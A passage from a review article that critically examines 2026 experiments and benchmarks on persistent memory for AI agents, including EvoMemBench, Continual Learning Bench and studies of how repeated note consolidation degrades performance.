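With $\alpha=0.2$, a note that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.4 after a failure. Zhang and colleagues report that MemRL significantly outperforms earlier methods on four benchmarks, including programming tasks and simulated household chores.

More elaborate memory systems do not necessarily produce more accurate answers. Omri and colleagues tested nine external memory systems with the same model, Qwen3-32B, on 300 questions about five long chat histories. BM25, a keyword search method, answered 47% correctly, Mem0 32% and Letta 28%. BM25 took 16 minutes to complete the test, while Mem0 took four hours and Letta more than 14, almost all of it spent writing notes. Questions about chat histories suit keyword search, and they found that BM25's lead narrowed or reversed on harder kinds of question. Still, anyone who claims that a complicated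 memory system is worth having should show that it outperforms keyword search.

### Reminders during one long task

Agents can lose track of information that is still in their context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that note a requirement early on and later violate it while fixing something else, or retry a command that has already failed. The paper's Proactive Memory Agent is a second model that monitors the first. It keeps a bank of facts about the task and records of what the agent has tried. After each step, it updates the bank and then decides whether to insert a short reminder before the agent's next action.

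The tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents solve problems on the command line, and τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service conversations with a simulated user. In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. Without memory, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. With memory, it received a reminder to rely on the verified records.

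Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the memory agent throughout:

| Working agent | Benchmark | Tasks | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-bench | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

All four comparisons favour memory, but the samples are small. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet solved seven more tasks with memory than without, and Opus solved two more. If Sonnet with memory had solved ten tasks that it failed without memory, and failed three that it had solved, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 9% of the time.

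Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Converted from percentages into τ²-bench tasks solved by Sonnet, their results are:

| Setup | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | Total (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Selective reminders | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| A reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
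| Advice from the second model, no bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Mem0 | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |

Showing Sonnet the whole bank was less effective than selecting a relevant reminder, even though the bank contained at least as much information. This fits the theory in the previous section, in which an agent needs only the part of its past that is relevant to its next decision.

The advice-only result weakens the claim that memory is responsible. Without a memory bank, Opus still watched Sonnet and commented, and Sonnet solved only one task fewer than with the full system. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that counts the three domains equally, where the full system leads by 64.3% to 61.0%, but that average gives each airline task more than twice the weight of a telecom task. They dismiss the always-on version's 0.3-point lead in the task-weighted average as ordinary variation between runs. By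 that standard, the full system's 0.4-point lead over plain advice is also too small to count.

The memory bank starts empty for each task and is used only within that task. The experiment therefore shows that timely reminders can help an agent, but not that experience from earlier tasks improves its performance on later ones.

### Fifteen methods on one model

*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own with the same model using each of 15 memory methods, including Mem0, ACE and ReasoningBank. Some tests clear the memory after every task, while others carry it over to later tasks.

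One within-task test used 200 multi-step problems involving software tools and limited the context window to different sizes. When a history exceeded the limit, the harness cut off its oldest part.

| Context limit (tokens) | No memory | Median of 15 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% |
| 32,000 | 35.5% | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| 64,000 | 45.3% | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| 128,000 | 39.5% | 40.5% | 48.0% |

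The best of the 15 methods beats the model alone by a wide margin, but choosing it after seeing the results overstates the benefit of memory. The median method gained 5.5 points with the shortest window and one point with the longest, where six of the 15 did worse than the model alone. ReasoningBank was best at three of the four window lengths. Methods that compress the history into a running summary did badly with the shortest window, probably because tool calls depend on exact details that a summary leaves out.

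When facts changed during a task, none of the memory methods did as well as giving the model the full history. With the complete text in its context window, DeepSeek correctly answered 65% of simple questions about updated facts, compared with 54% for BM25 and 49% for Mem0. An old fact and its replacement are usually about the same thing, so a search tends to return both, and the model still has to work out which is current.

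The tests that carry memory over from one task to the next are closer to the subject here. Pooling the scores across categories gives the following success rates:

| Method | Software tools (200 tasks) | Web search (270) | Simulated household (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 45.0% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
| Embedding search over past runs | 65.5% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Mem0 | 53.0% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
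| ACE | 43.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| ReasoningBank | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no memory | 69.5% | 73.7% | 54.5% |

These substantial gains are the best evidence in this group of experiments for the first claim, that persistent memory makes agents better at their work. ReasoningBank raised the success rate in all three areas, including by 23.5 points on software tools. A plain search over past runs achieved 20.5 of those points, so most of that gain didn't require ReasoningBank. ACE was slightly worse than no memory on software tools, mainly because its success rate on a set of 50 stock-trading tasks fell from 54% to 14%.

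The last row is relevant to the second claim, that missing memory is the main thing holding agents back. On software tools, Gemini without memory did slightly better than DeepSeek with the best memory, so changing the model helped about as much as adding memory. In the simulated household, Gemini did much worse than DeepSeek, and the better memory methods clearly improved DeepSeek's results. Whether it is better to change the model or add memory therefore depends on the task.

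Wang and colleagues also conclude that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. They used a set of 884 questions in which several questions share the same background material. On the hardest third, DeepSeek scored 0% without memory and 13% with ACE, while on the easiest third it scored 52.1% without memory and 44.8% with ACE. But Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into thirds by DeepSeek's own score without memory. Even if DeepSeek were simply run again without memory, its score on the hardest third could not fall, and its score on the easiest third would probably drop.

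Averaging the three groups removes most of this distortion. DeepSeek then scores 21.6% without memory, 24.8% with ACE, 21.5% with ReasoningBank and 20.0% with Mem0. ACE's lead is also fragile, because the overall score gives equal weight to four types of question, one of which has only 27 questions in total. ACE scored 33.3% on the hard questions of that type, where scores move in steps of 11.1 points, which suggests there are nine such questions. If so, three correct answers account for nearly two-thirds of ACE's score on the hardest third.

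### Notes about the task and notes for later tasks

In *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026) separate two kinds of memory that many experiments combine. Their system, MemSidecar, has a Global Memory for user preferences and knowledge that apply to many tasks, and a Workspace Memory for the progress, results and working methods of one project. They tested it on MCP-Persona, a set of 173 tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and messaging, with 724 checkpoints to score partial progress. GPT-5.4-mini performed the tasks, and a smaller model managed the memory.

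MemSidecar can deliver notes in two ways. In Hooks mode, each note has a condition, and the harness inserts the note when the agent's situation or next action meets that condition. For example, a note saying "run the tests before deploying" would appear when the agent was about to deploy. In Foresight mode, a separate model predicts what the agent will need to look up and retrieves it in advance.

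| Memory available | Hooks | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| Global only | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Workspace only | 38.7% | 39.9% |

Removing either layer lowered the score, and removing Workspace Memory lowered it more. In Hooks mode, the score fell by 4.8 points, or about 35 of the 724 checkpoints, without Workspace Memory and by 2.6 points without Global Memory. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks across several sessions, removing Global Memory lowered the score more, so neither layer is more important in general. Workspace Memory includes reusable skills as well as the state of the current task, so these figures do not neatly separate the effects of persistent and temporary memory. The experiment also had no run without any memory, so it measures what each layer adds to the other but not how much the two add together.

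Another test in the same paper helps explain why a full store may do so little. Zhuang and colleagues made an agent that used Mem0 also search its memory whenever an action called for personal information. Its score rose from 29.5% to 35.3%, and its running time from 181 to 330 seconds. The agent had been missing useful notes because it did not look for them. In one task, it posted a meeting notice on Slack, did some other work and then had to react to the notice. Mem0 had saved the notice's details but failed to retrieve the reference the agent needed to find the notice.

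### Work that leaves its own record

An agent has less use for notes when it can recover the information from the work itself. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on the same tasks with their full history and with a memory that replaced older parts of it with a summary. On 1,041 programming tasks, which required fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% with either form of memory. With the summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored one percentage point lower and GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.2 points lower. With this many tasks, the comparison would very likely have detected a gain of five points. Xu and colleagues explain that progress in programming is stored in the files, which the agent can read again. The agent in the accounts example can likewise reread the corrected ledger.

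Conversations and websites keep less of a record of what an agent has already done. An agent working through a long list of emails, for example, may be unable to tell from the page which ones it has already dealt with. On 140 difficult web tasks, Haiku improved from 34.3% to 38.6% with a structured summary, but by only 0.7 points with an ordinary one.

Xu and colleagues also wrote research questions whose answers depend on facts found several steps earlier. In the first version, models scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 without any memory because they could answer many of the questions from their training. After the researchers replaced the names and numbers with fictional ones, the score without memory fell to 0.009 on the longest chains of facts, compared with 0.518 for A-Mem, a system that links related notes. This shows that the memory stores and retrieves what it should, but not how much it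 would improve an ordinary job, because the researchers designed the questions to be impossible to answer without memory.

All of these tests again take place within one task, but the reasoning also applies to later sessions. A coding agent that returns to a project can reread the code, but an agent that returns to a customer can look up what was said in an earlier phone call only if someone wrote it down.

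### Other explanations for the gains

A memory system often adds computation, as the advice-only result in Wu and colleagues' experiment shows. The memory agent in that experiment was also a stronger model than the one it helped. Sonnet with Opus as its memory agent solved 61.8% of the τ²-bench tasks, whereas Opus alone solved 66.2%, so a company already paying to run Opus at every step would have gotten better results by having Opus do the tasks itself. Two other results suggest that using a stronger helper doesn't fully explain the gains. Opus gained about 2.5 points on each benchmark when a second copy of Opus acted as its memory agent. And when Wu and colleagues trained a small open model to act as the memory agent for a larger one, the larger model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks. Before that training, the small model's reminders had slightly lowered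 scores on a different set of tasks.

Playbooks also need extra computation, because the agent has to practise. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its rival method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice runs. ReasoningBank's repeated attempts also use extra computation. An agent that tries a task five times will sometimes succeed because it had five chances, so the fair comparison is with a stateless agent that also gets five.

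The baseline can be unreliable. Xu and colleagues ran Haiku without memory on the 288 tasks of their version of τ²-bench for two separate comparisons, and it scored 50.0% in one and 57.6% in the other, a difference of 22 tasks. A simple summary improved the score by 8.7 points over the lower baseline, but the same result would be only 1.1 points above the higher one. Gains of a few points from a single run are common in this literature and deserve little weight unless they recur across models and tasks.

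The benefit of memory also depends on how similar the stored tasks are to the test tasks. In EvoMemBench's software-tool tests, the agent works through 50 tasks in one environment, all with the same tools, before the memory resets. Some of what it saves could be close to a solution for a later task, which would help explain why plain search does so well. Wang and colleagues checked this by building a memory in one environment, freezing it and using it in another. The benefit mostly survived transfer between tool environments, presumably because checking a result before the next call is good practice in all of them. Transfer between types of household task had an erratic and sometimes negative effect. Testing on similar tasks is reasonable if the real job is repetitive, as monthly accounts are, but the resulting gain is weak evidence about how much memory would help an agent whose work changes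 every week.

The stateful agent may also be learning from feedback that the stateless one never gets. MemRL uses the outcome of each task to rate the notes that the agent used, and ReasoningBank requires some way to distinguish successes from failures. A program can check the result of a benchmark task within seconds, but if an agent in an office books insurance wrongly, the first sign may be an auditor's letter the following spring. By then the agent will have repeated the mistake every month and may have recorded each one as a success.

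## Tests of whether agents improve over a sequence of related jobs

An agent that learns from experience should do its tenth job better than it would have done without the first nine. Most memory tests cannot show whether it does, because they only require the system to answer questions about a stored record.

### What recall tests leave out

LoCoMo, the best-known test of this kind, consists of long conversations between two invented people. An average conversation has 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over as many as 32 sessions, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986 questions about the conversations, but researchers normally leave out the adversarial ones and use the remaining 1,540. A conversation of 16,000 tokens fits easily into a current model's context window, so a system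 can do well on LoCoMo without persistent memory.

Newer tests use records of agents at work. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 451 questions about things that an experienced colleague would know. Each question comes with up to 500 records, or about 115 million tokens, from agents operating websites such as online shops and an office administration system. A memory system searches the records and passes what it finds to a fixed model, which answers the question. The best system, a coding agent that searches the records as ordinary files, scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the best conventional retrieval system.

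Some of the questions concern "gotchas", recurring problems peculiar to one website. These questions come closest to testing whether an agent learns from mistakes. In a preliminary test, Wu, Ji and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex only the records that contained the answers. It answered 90% of all the questions correctly but only 52% of those about gotchas, so finding the right record was evidently not the only difficulty.

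*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,496 questions about individual records of agents' work in areas such as programming, web browsing and games. Many memory systems using Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-32B did when it read the record directly. Zhao and colleagues think this is because designers built those systems for conversations, which contain a lot of repetition and small talk. An agent's work record contains much less of either, so a summary is more likely to leave out something important.

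In all three tests, the question specifies what to look for, whereas the accounts agent has to recognise, without a prompt, that an old correction is relevant. Recall tests do have the advantage of isolating the memory system. When an agent fails at a whole job, it can be hard to tell whether it forgot something or did the work badly.

That ambiguity affects MemoryArena, whose tasks are linked. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores do poorly on these tasks. This shows that good recall is not enough, but the tasks also require planning and even research-level mathematics, so an agent that remembered everything could still fail. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several kinds of memory with a small model, Qwen3-8B,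 on MemoryArena's 270 travel-planning tasks. All of them scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. The model was probably too weak at planning for any memory system to make a visible difference.

### Six series of jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. Each of its six tasks is a series of jobs with a hidden structure that the agent can discover as it works. Most of the tasks also change partway through, or appear to.

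| Task | Jobs | What the agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Software repair | 19 faults | The layout and testing habits of two projects | The project, after nine faults |
| Disease studies | 20 reports | Which traits predict survival | The variables and patients in each study |
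| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks | The database, after 20 questions |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | The opponent, four times |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | Which store's figures are visible |

In the database task, an agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each one. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers the column meanings and price units can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20, a new column appears with updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. A query based on old notes therefore still runs, but returns outdated prices.

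Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times on each task in stateful mode, changing the order of the jobs where the design allowed. They ran each system once in stateless mode for comparison.

### How the gain is calculated

The tasks use different scales, such as profit in poker and forecasting accuracy in furniture sales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the distance between the stateless score and the maximum:

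$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\,sf}-\bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{max}-\bar r^{\,sl}}$$

Here $\bar r^{\,sf}$ and $\bar r^{\,sl}$ are the average stateful and stateless scores, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average. In the database task, a correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 available queries that the agent used. Suppose an agent that gets every answer right uses nine queries per question without memory, scoring 0.40, and an average of 6.75 with memory, scoring 0.55. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, because it gains 0.05 out of a possible 0.20.

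A system with a very low stateless score can have a high gain and still perform badly. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which compares every system's stateful score with GPT-5.4's score without memory. A negative reward means the system did worse with memory than GPT-5.4 did without it.

### Full history against notes

The simplest systems in the test keep the whole history of earlier jobs in the context window. In the notepad systems, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 stores extracted facts and ACE stores a playbook, as described in the previous section. Claude Code and Codex continue a single conversation and compress it when it gets too long. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals. Codex has none because it was generally run only once per task.

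| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
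| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% ± 4.7 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% ± 3.4 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% ± 4.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

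Every system had a positive overall gain, which is good evidence for the first claim, that persistent memory makes agents better at their work. Sonnet with its full history gained the most, 25.4%, compared with 18.2% for Sonnet with a notepad. ACE gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE and for the notepads with Sonnet and GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 matched the full history on gain at almost exactly the same cost. The full history had a higher reward, but the margins of error are too wide to establish a real difference.

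The more expensive models did not learn more. Opus gained less than Sonnet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash, with both models in each pair using the same method. This is some evidence against Lambert's view that scaling will solve the problem, but two pairs of models from the same few months are too small a sample to show whether that view is right.

### Where memory helped

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The published totals for each task give these normalised gains:

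| Task | Sonnet, full history | Sonnet, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 70.9% | 75.0% | 56.7% | 42.3% | 13.4% |
| Database questions | 25.3% | 11.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Radio monitoring | 24.0% | 23.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair | 22.6% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 27.4% | 17.6% |
| Disease studies | 6.9% | 16.5% | −1.6% | −2.8% | 13.4% |
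| Poker | 2.8% | −24.5% | −3.8% | −1.6% | 0.2% |

The furniture sales task accounts for nearly half of the leading system's average gain, which would be 16.3% without it. In that task, a stateless agent sees only one store's figures for one year, while a stateful agent can collect figures from several stores and years and keep its forecasting code. In radio monitoring, a stateless agent cannot know about a channel that is silent during the current scan. The benefit in both tasks comes largely from keeping data that is no longer available.

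Poker and the disease studies depend more on working out a pattern from many cases, and memory helped much less on them. Patel's argument about employees concerns this kind of learning as well as remembering facts. In poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands without memory and 340 with its full history. With a notepad, it won only 115, perhaps because its notes on one opponent misled it against the next. GPT-5.4 won about 134 without memory, so the choice of model made a much larger difference than giving Sonnet its full history.

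An agent can improve and still predict poorly, so the gain needs a second measure beside it. In the disease studies, Sonnet's notepad produced a gain of 16.5%, but Sonnet's predictions with it were still worse than predicting the study's average survival rate for every group of patients.

In software repair, the 12 systems gained an average of only 0.64 points out of a possible 19. This fits *MemGym*'s point that programming work leaves its own record. The models may also have learned the layout of both projects in training, since both are public.

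Across the 12 systems and six tasks, 16 of the 72 gains were negative, all of them in software repair, the disease studies and poker.

### How the agents failed

To find out what kind of learning was missing, Asawa and colleagues split each gain into two parts:

$$\hat g=\hat g_{stab}+\hat g_{plas}$$

The first part, stability, is measured on the first job after each change, when an agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. The second, plasticity, is measured on the remaining jobs, when the agent has already seen the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, so their gains came from adapting within each stage. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. But few jobs come right after a change (only five of the 120 poker hands), so the stability estimates are based on little data.

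In the furniture task, one agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year up to 2039. Its score then changed only from 0.945 to 0.936, but the agent let this latest result override several years of experience and decided that it had underestimated sales of the same bed. Its new forecast grew by 16% a year, which raised the figure for 2039 to 499.

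In the disease studies, another agent had the opposite problem. At study 15 of 20, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it concluded that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same average figures. A better memory store would not have helped, because the agent did not recognise that the information it already had was relevant.

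### How much weight the gains can bear

The leading agent's gain of 25.4% understates how much of the attainable improvement it made, because the formula's maximum is a perfect score from the first job onwards, which no learner could achieve. In radio monitoring, for example, an agent would have to report channels that had not yet transmitted anything. In the database task, even an agent that knew every column would normally need one query to fetch the answer. Nobody has calculated how much lower the attainable maximum is.

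The single stateless run is a more serious weakness. The margins of error for reward and gain are identical in the task-by-task results, so they reflect only variation between the stateful runs. In the disease studies, five systems using GPT-5.4 all started without memory in stateless mode, but their total scores ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a possible 3.24. The notepad system had the highest stateless score. If it had scored the same as the full-history system in that mode, its overall gain would have been about 12% instead of 7.8%. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of the variation in stateless scores, but small differences in the ranking deserve little weight.

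The series are also short, as Asawa and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the full history in context works well for 40 database questions, but two years of work on the same database would not fit in the context window, and notes could then work better. The comparison also leaves out methods that train the model's weights, and its newest models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, date from the spring of 2026.

Finally, the designers chose jobs in which experience should help and rejected those that a strong model could do without it. That makes sense in a test of learning, but it means the results cannot show how much ordinary work depends on experience in this way. They support the first claim for jobs with hidden, recurring structure, but provide little evidence on the second, that missing memory is the main thing holding agents back.

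### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on work closer to a professional's. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, each consisting of five successive assignments in the same job. In one task, a team maintains a chip built around an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first identifies which later fixes to the processor affect the chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter and adapts a fix to the old version. In the fifth assignment, it must write a notice for customers, using tests it ran in the second and fourth.

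An agent must satisfy every item on a hidden checklist to pass a level and reach the next one. Levels it never reaches count as failures. The harness keeps its stored state throughout a ladder of levels and from one ladder to the next, while the model's weights stay frozen.

*Continual Learning Exam* reports results for 17 combinations of harness and model. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.17% of levels with one submission per level. In a second run, agents received feedback after a failed submission and could revise their work once. Opus 5 then passed 47.67% of levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). GPT-5.6-Sol, running in Codex, passed 33.17%. The median improvement between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points.

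That improvement comes from having feedback and a second attempt at the same assignment, so it doesn't measure learning from earlier jobs. Measuring that would require wiping the agent's memory before each ladder and comparing the results with those from runs in which it keeps its memory. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a comparison but reports no results from one. Its scores therefore reflect both the ability to do the work and the ability to learn from it, and 47.67% cannot be compared with the 25.4% gain in Continual Learning Bench.

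In the second run, the median chance of passing the next level rose from 55% after the first level to 80% after the fourth. This could happen without any learning, because only agents that passed the earlier levels are still counted. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 90% chance of passing each level on half of the ladders and a 30% chance on the other half. It will pass 60% of first levels, 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third, because it fails early on most of the hard ladders. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the same point about selection.

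The low scores at the highest levels are equally hard to interpret, because the average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. With checklists of those lengths, an agent that satisfied each item 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass the first level 68% of the time but the fifth only 47% of the time, even if it remembered everything. Grading adds some uncertainty too. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.86% of individual items in a validation sample, but a single grading error can fail a whole level.

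The harness made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and in their second run they passed an average of 28.17% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.75% with OpenClaw. Better memory may be part of the reason, but harnesses also differ in how they use tools and manage the current job, and Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens. Even within one ladder, an agent doesn't have to rely on its notes, because its earlier files and application records remain available.

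Newer models were not always better. With Hermes-Agent in the second run, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.67% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.67%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drop from 3.7 to 3.8 could be due to chance.

### When the right information is already in the window

A third benchmark, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is easily confused with Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues later abbreviated to "CL-BENCH". *CL-bench* tests whether a model can read a text containing knowledge that it could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and apply that knowledge. It contains 500 such texts and 1,899 tasks. Everything the model needs is in the context window, so it has nothing to store or retrieve.

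Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored the text. A later study, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), found that twelve methods meant to reduce this problem improved little on giving the model the full text.

GPT-5.1 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But these results show a weakness in using retrieved text, which external memory cannot fix because even perfect retrieval only supplies the right notes. If models get better at using them, existing notes will become more useful without any change to the memory system.

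## Experiments in which stored memory makes agents worse

In Continual Learning Bench, memory sometimes lowered an agent's score. A stored note can do harm in four ways. It can be wrong because the agent drew a false lesson. It can become outdated, like a rule about a bank the company no longer uses. It can be true but mislead the agent when retrieved for a different kind of job. Or it can lose an essential detail when a model merges it with other notes (lossy consolidation). Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn of all four in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. They found that researchers had worked much more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

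### When more experience lowers the score

The most detailed evidence concerns consolidation, in which a language model turns records of past jobs into written lessons and keeps revising them as new records arrive. ACE and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which writes down reusable sequences of steps, both work this way. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on tasks that included simulated household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and everyday apps (AppWorld).

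On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini completed 20% of 50 new shopping tasks without memory. It completed 64% with AWM notes from eight earlier records, but only 20% with notes from 128 records. In ScienceWorld, where each update added four records, scores peaked around step 20 and then declined until step 100, sometimes falling below the score without memory. The turning point depends on the benchmark and the method, so these figures don't show how many jobs it generally takes before notes start to do harm.

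To find out where the loss occurs, Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a sequence of puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the agent has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule behind each puzzle selects certain objects, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame, and applies one of seven operations to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The puzzles are grouped into six families by which objects the rule selects. The researchers have a correct program for every puzzle, so they can rule out bad evidence as the source of a bad lesson.

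GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. Zhang and colleagues then gave it the same puzzles with their correct solutions and had it update its notes after each one. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the accuracy.) When the model instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

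A model's score on puzzles it has already solved can only fall or stay the same, so the repeat of the experiment is more informative. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten passes. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs without memory, but only 20 with the final notes. Selection may explain part of that difference, because a model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten new attempts in a row. But selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, because both figures come from runs with memory.

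### One lesson for every puzzle

In one run, GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, and after 190 updates its memory contained a single entry. The entry was a correct solution for one family with one operation: treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside.

The next puzzle was much simpler and required erasing every object of a certain colour. Without memory, GPT-5.4 wrote an eight-line program and scored 10 out of 10. With memory, it looked for a frame, found no object that counted as inside it, returned an empty grid and scored 0 out of 10.

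The process starts when the model groups different kinds of cases together. Zhang and colleagues found that a model forced to write a lesson at every step routinely merged puzzles from different families. In another run, the model added an instruction to an entry about frames, which was to find a matching shape outside the frame and copy its colour into the centre of the object inside. That instruction combines pieces of two other families, and no family in the set uses it.

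The merged lesson about hollowing out objects is also too broad. It doesn't specify when it applies, so it reads like advice for any puzzle. A lesson that began with "if the grid contains a frame" would have been less harmful.

Each later rewrite starts from the previous version of the notes, so it inherits that version's errors. In a run with 200 puzzles, an early entry about frames explained how to mirror the objects inside. A later version replaced the mirroring with a recolouring step, and the last version replaced that with a step for shifting objects. GPT-5-mini lost even more detail when it rewrote, 50 times, its notes on a single puzzle, which involved recolouring the largest object. In the first version it mentioned "max size", but in the last it recommended finding the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

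The accounts agent could make the same kind of mistake. "Spread annual licences over twelve months" might become "spread costs over twelve months", and the agent would then spread March's rent over the whole year.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same stream of puzzles while restricting what the model could do to its notes. GPT-5.4 had to update its memory after every puzzle, and the figures show its accuracy at step 400:

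| What happens at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| It adds notes but can't change old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes notes but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| It adds notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't support this well. Forbidding it recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best results. Hiding the old notes recovered another 20, which suggests that the larger problem is that earlier lessons influence new ones. Turning a record into a lesson even once accounts for the last 6.6 points.

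The raw records contained working programs for puzzles from the same families, an advantage that an office agent might not have. In a related comparison, the agent solved 86% of puzzles when its context contained earlier solutions as code, and 66% when it contained them in ordinary language. Some of the loss may therefore come from translating programs into prose. A manager's rule about licences would lose less because it is already prose.

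### Keeping the records

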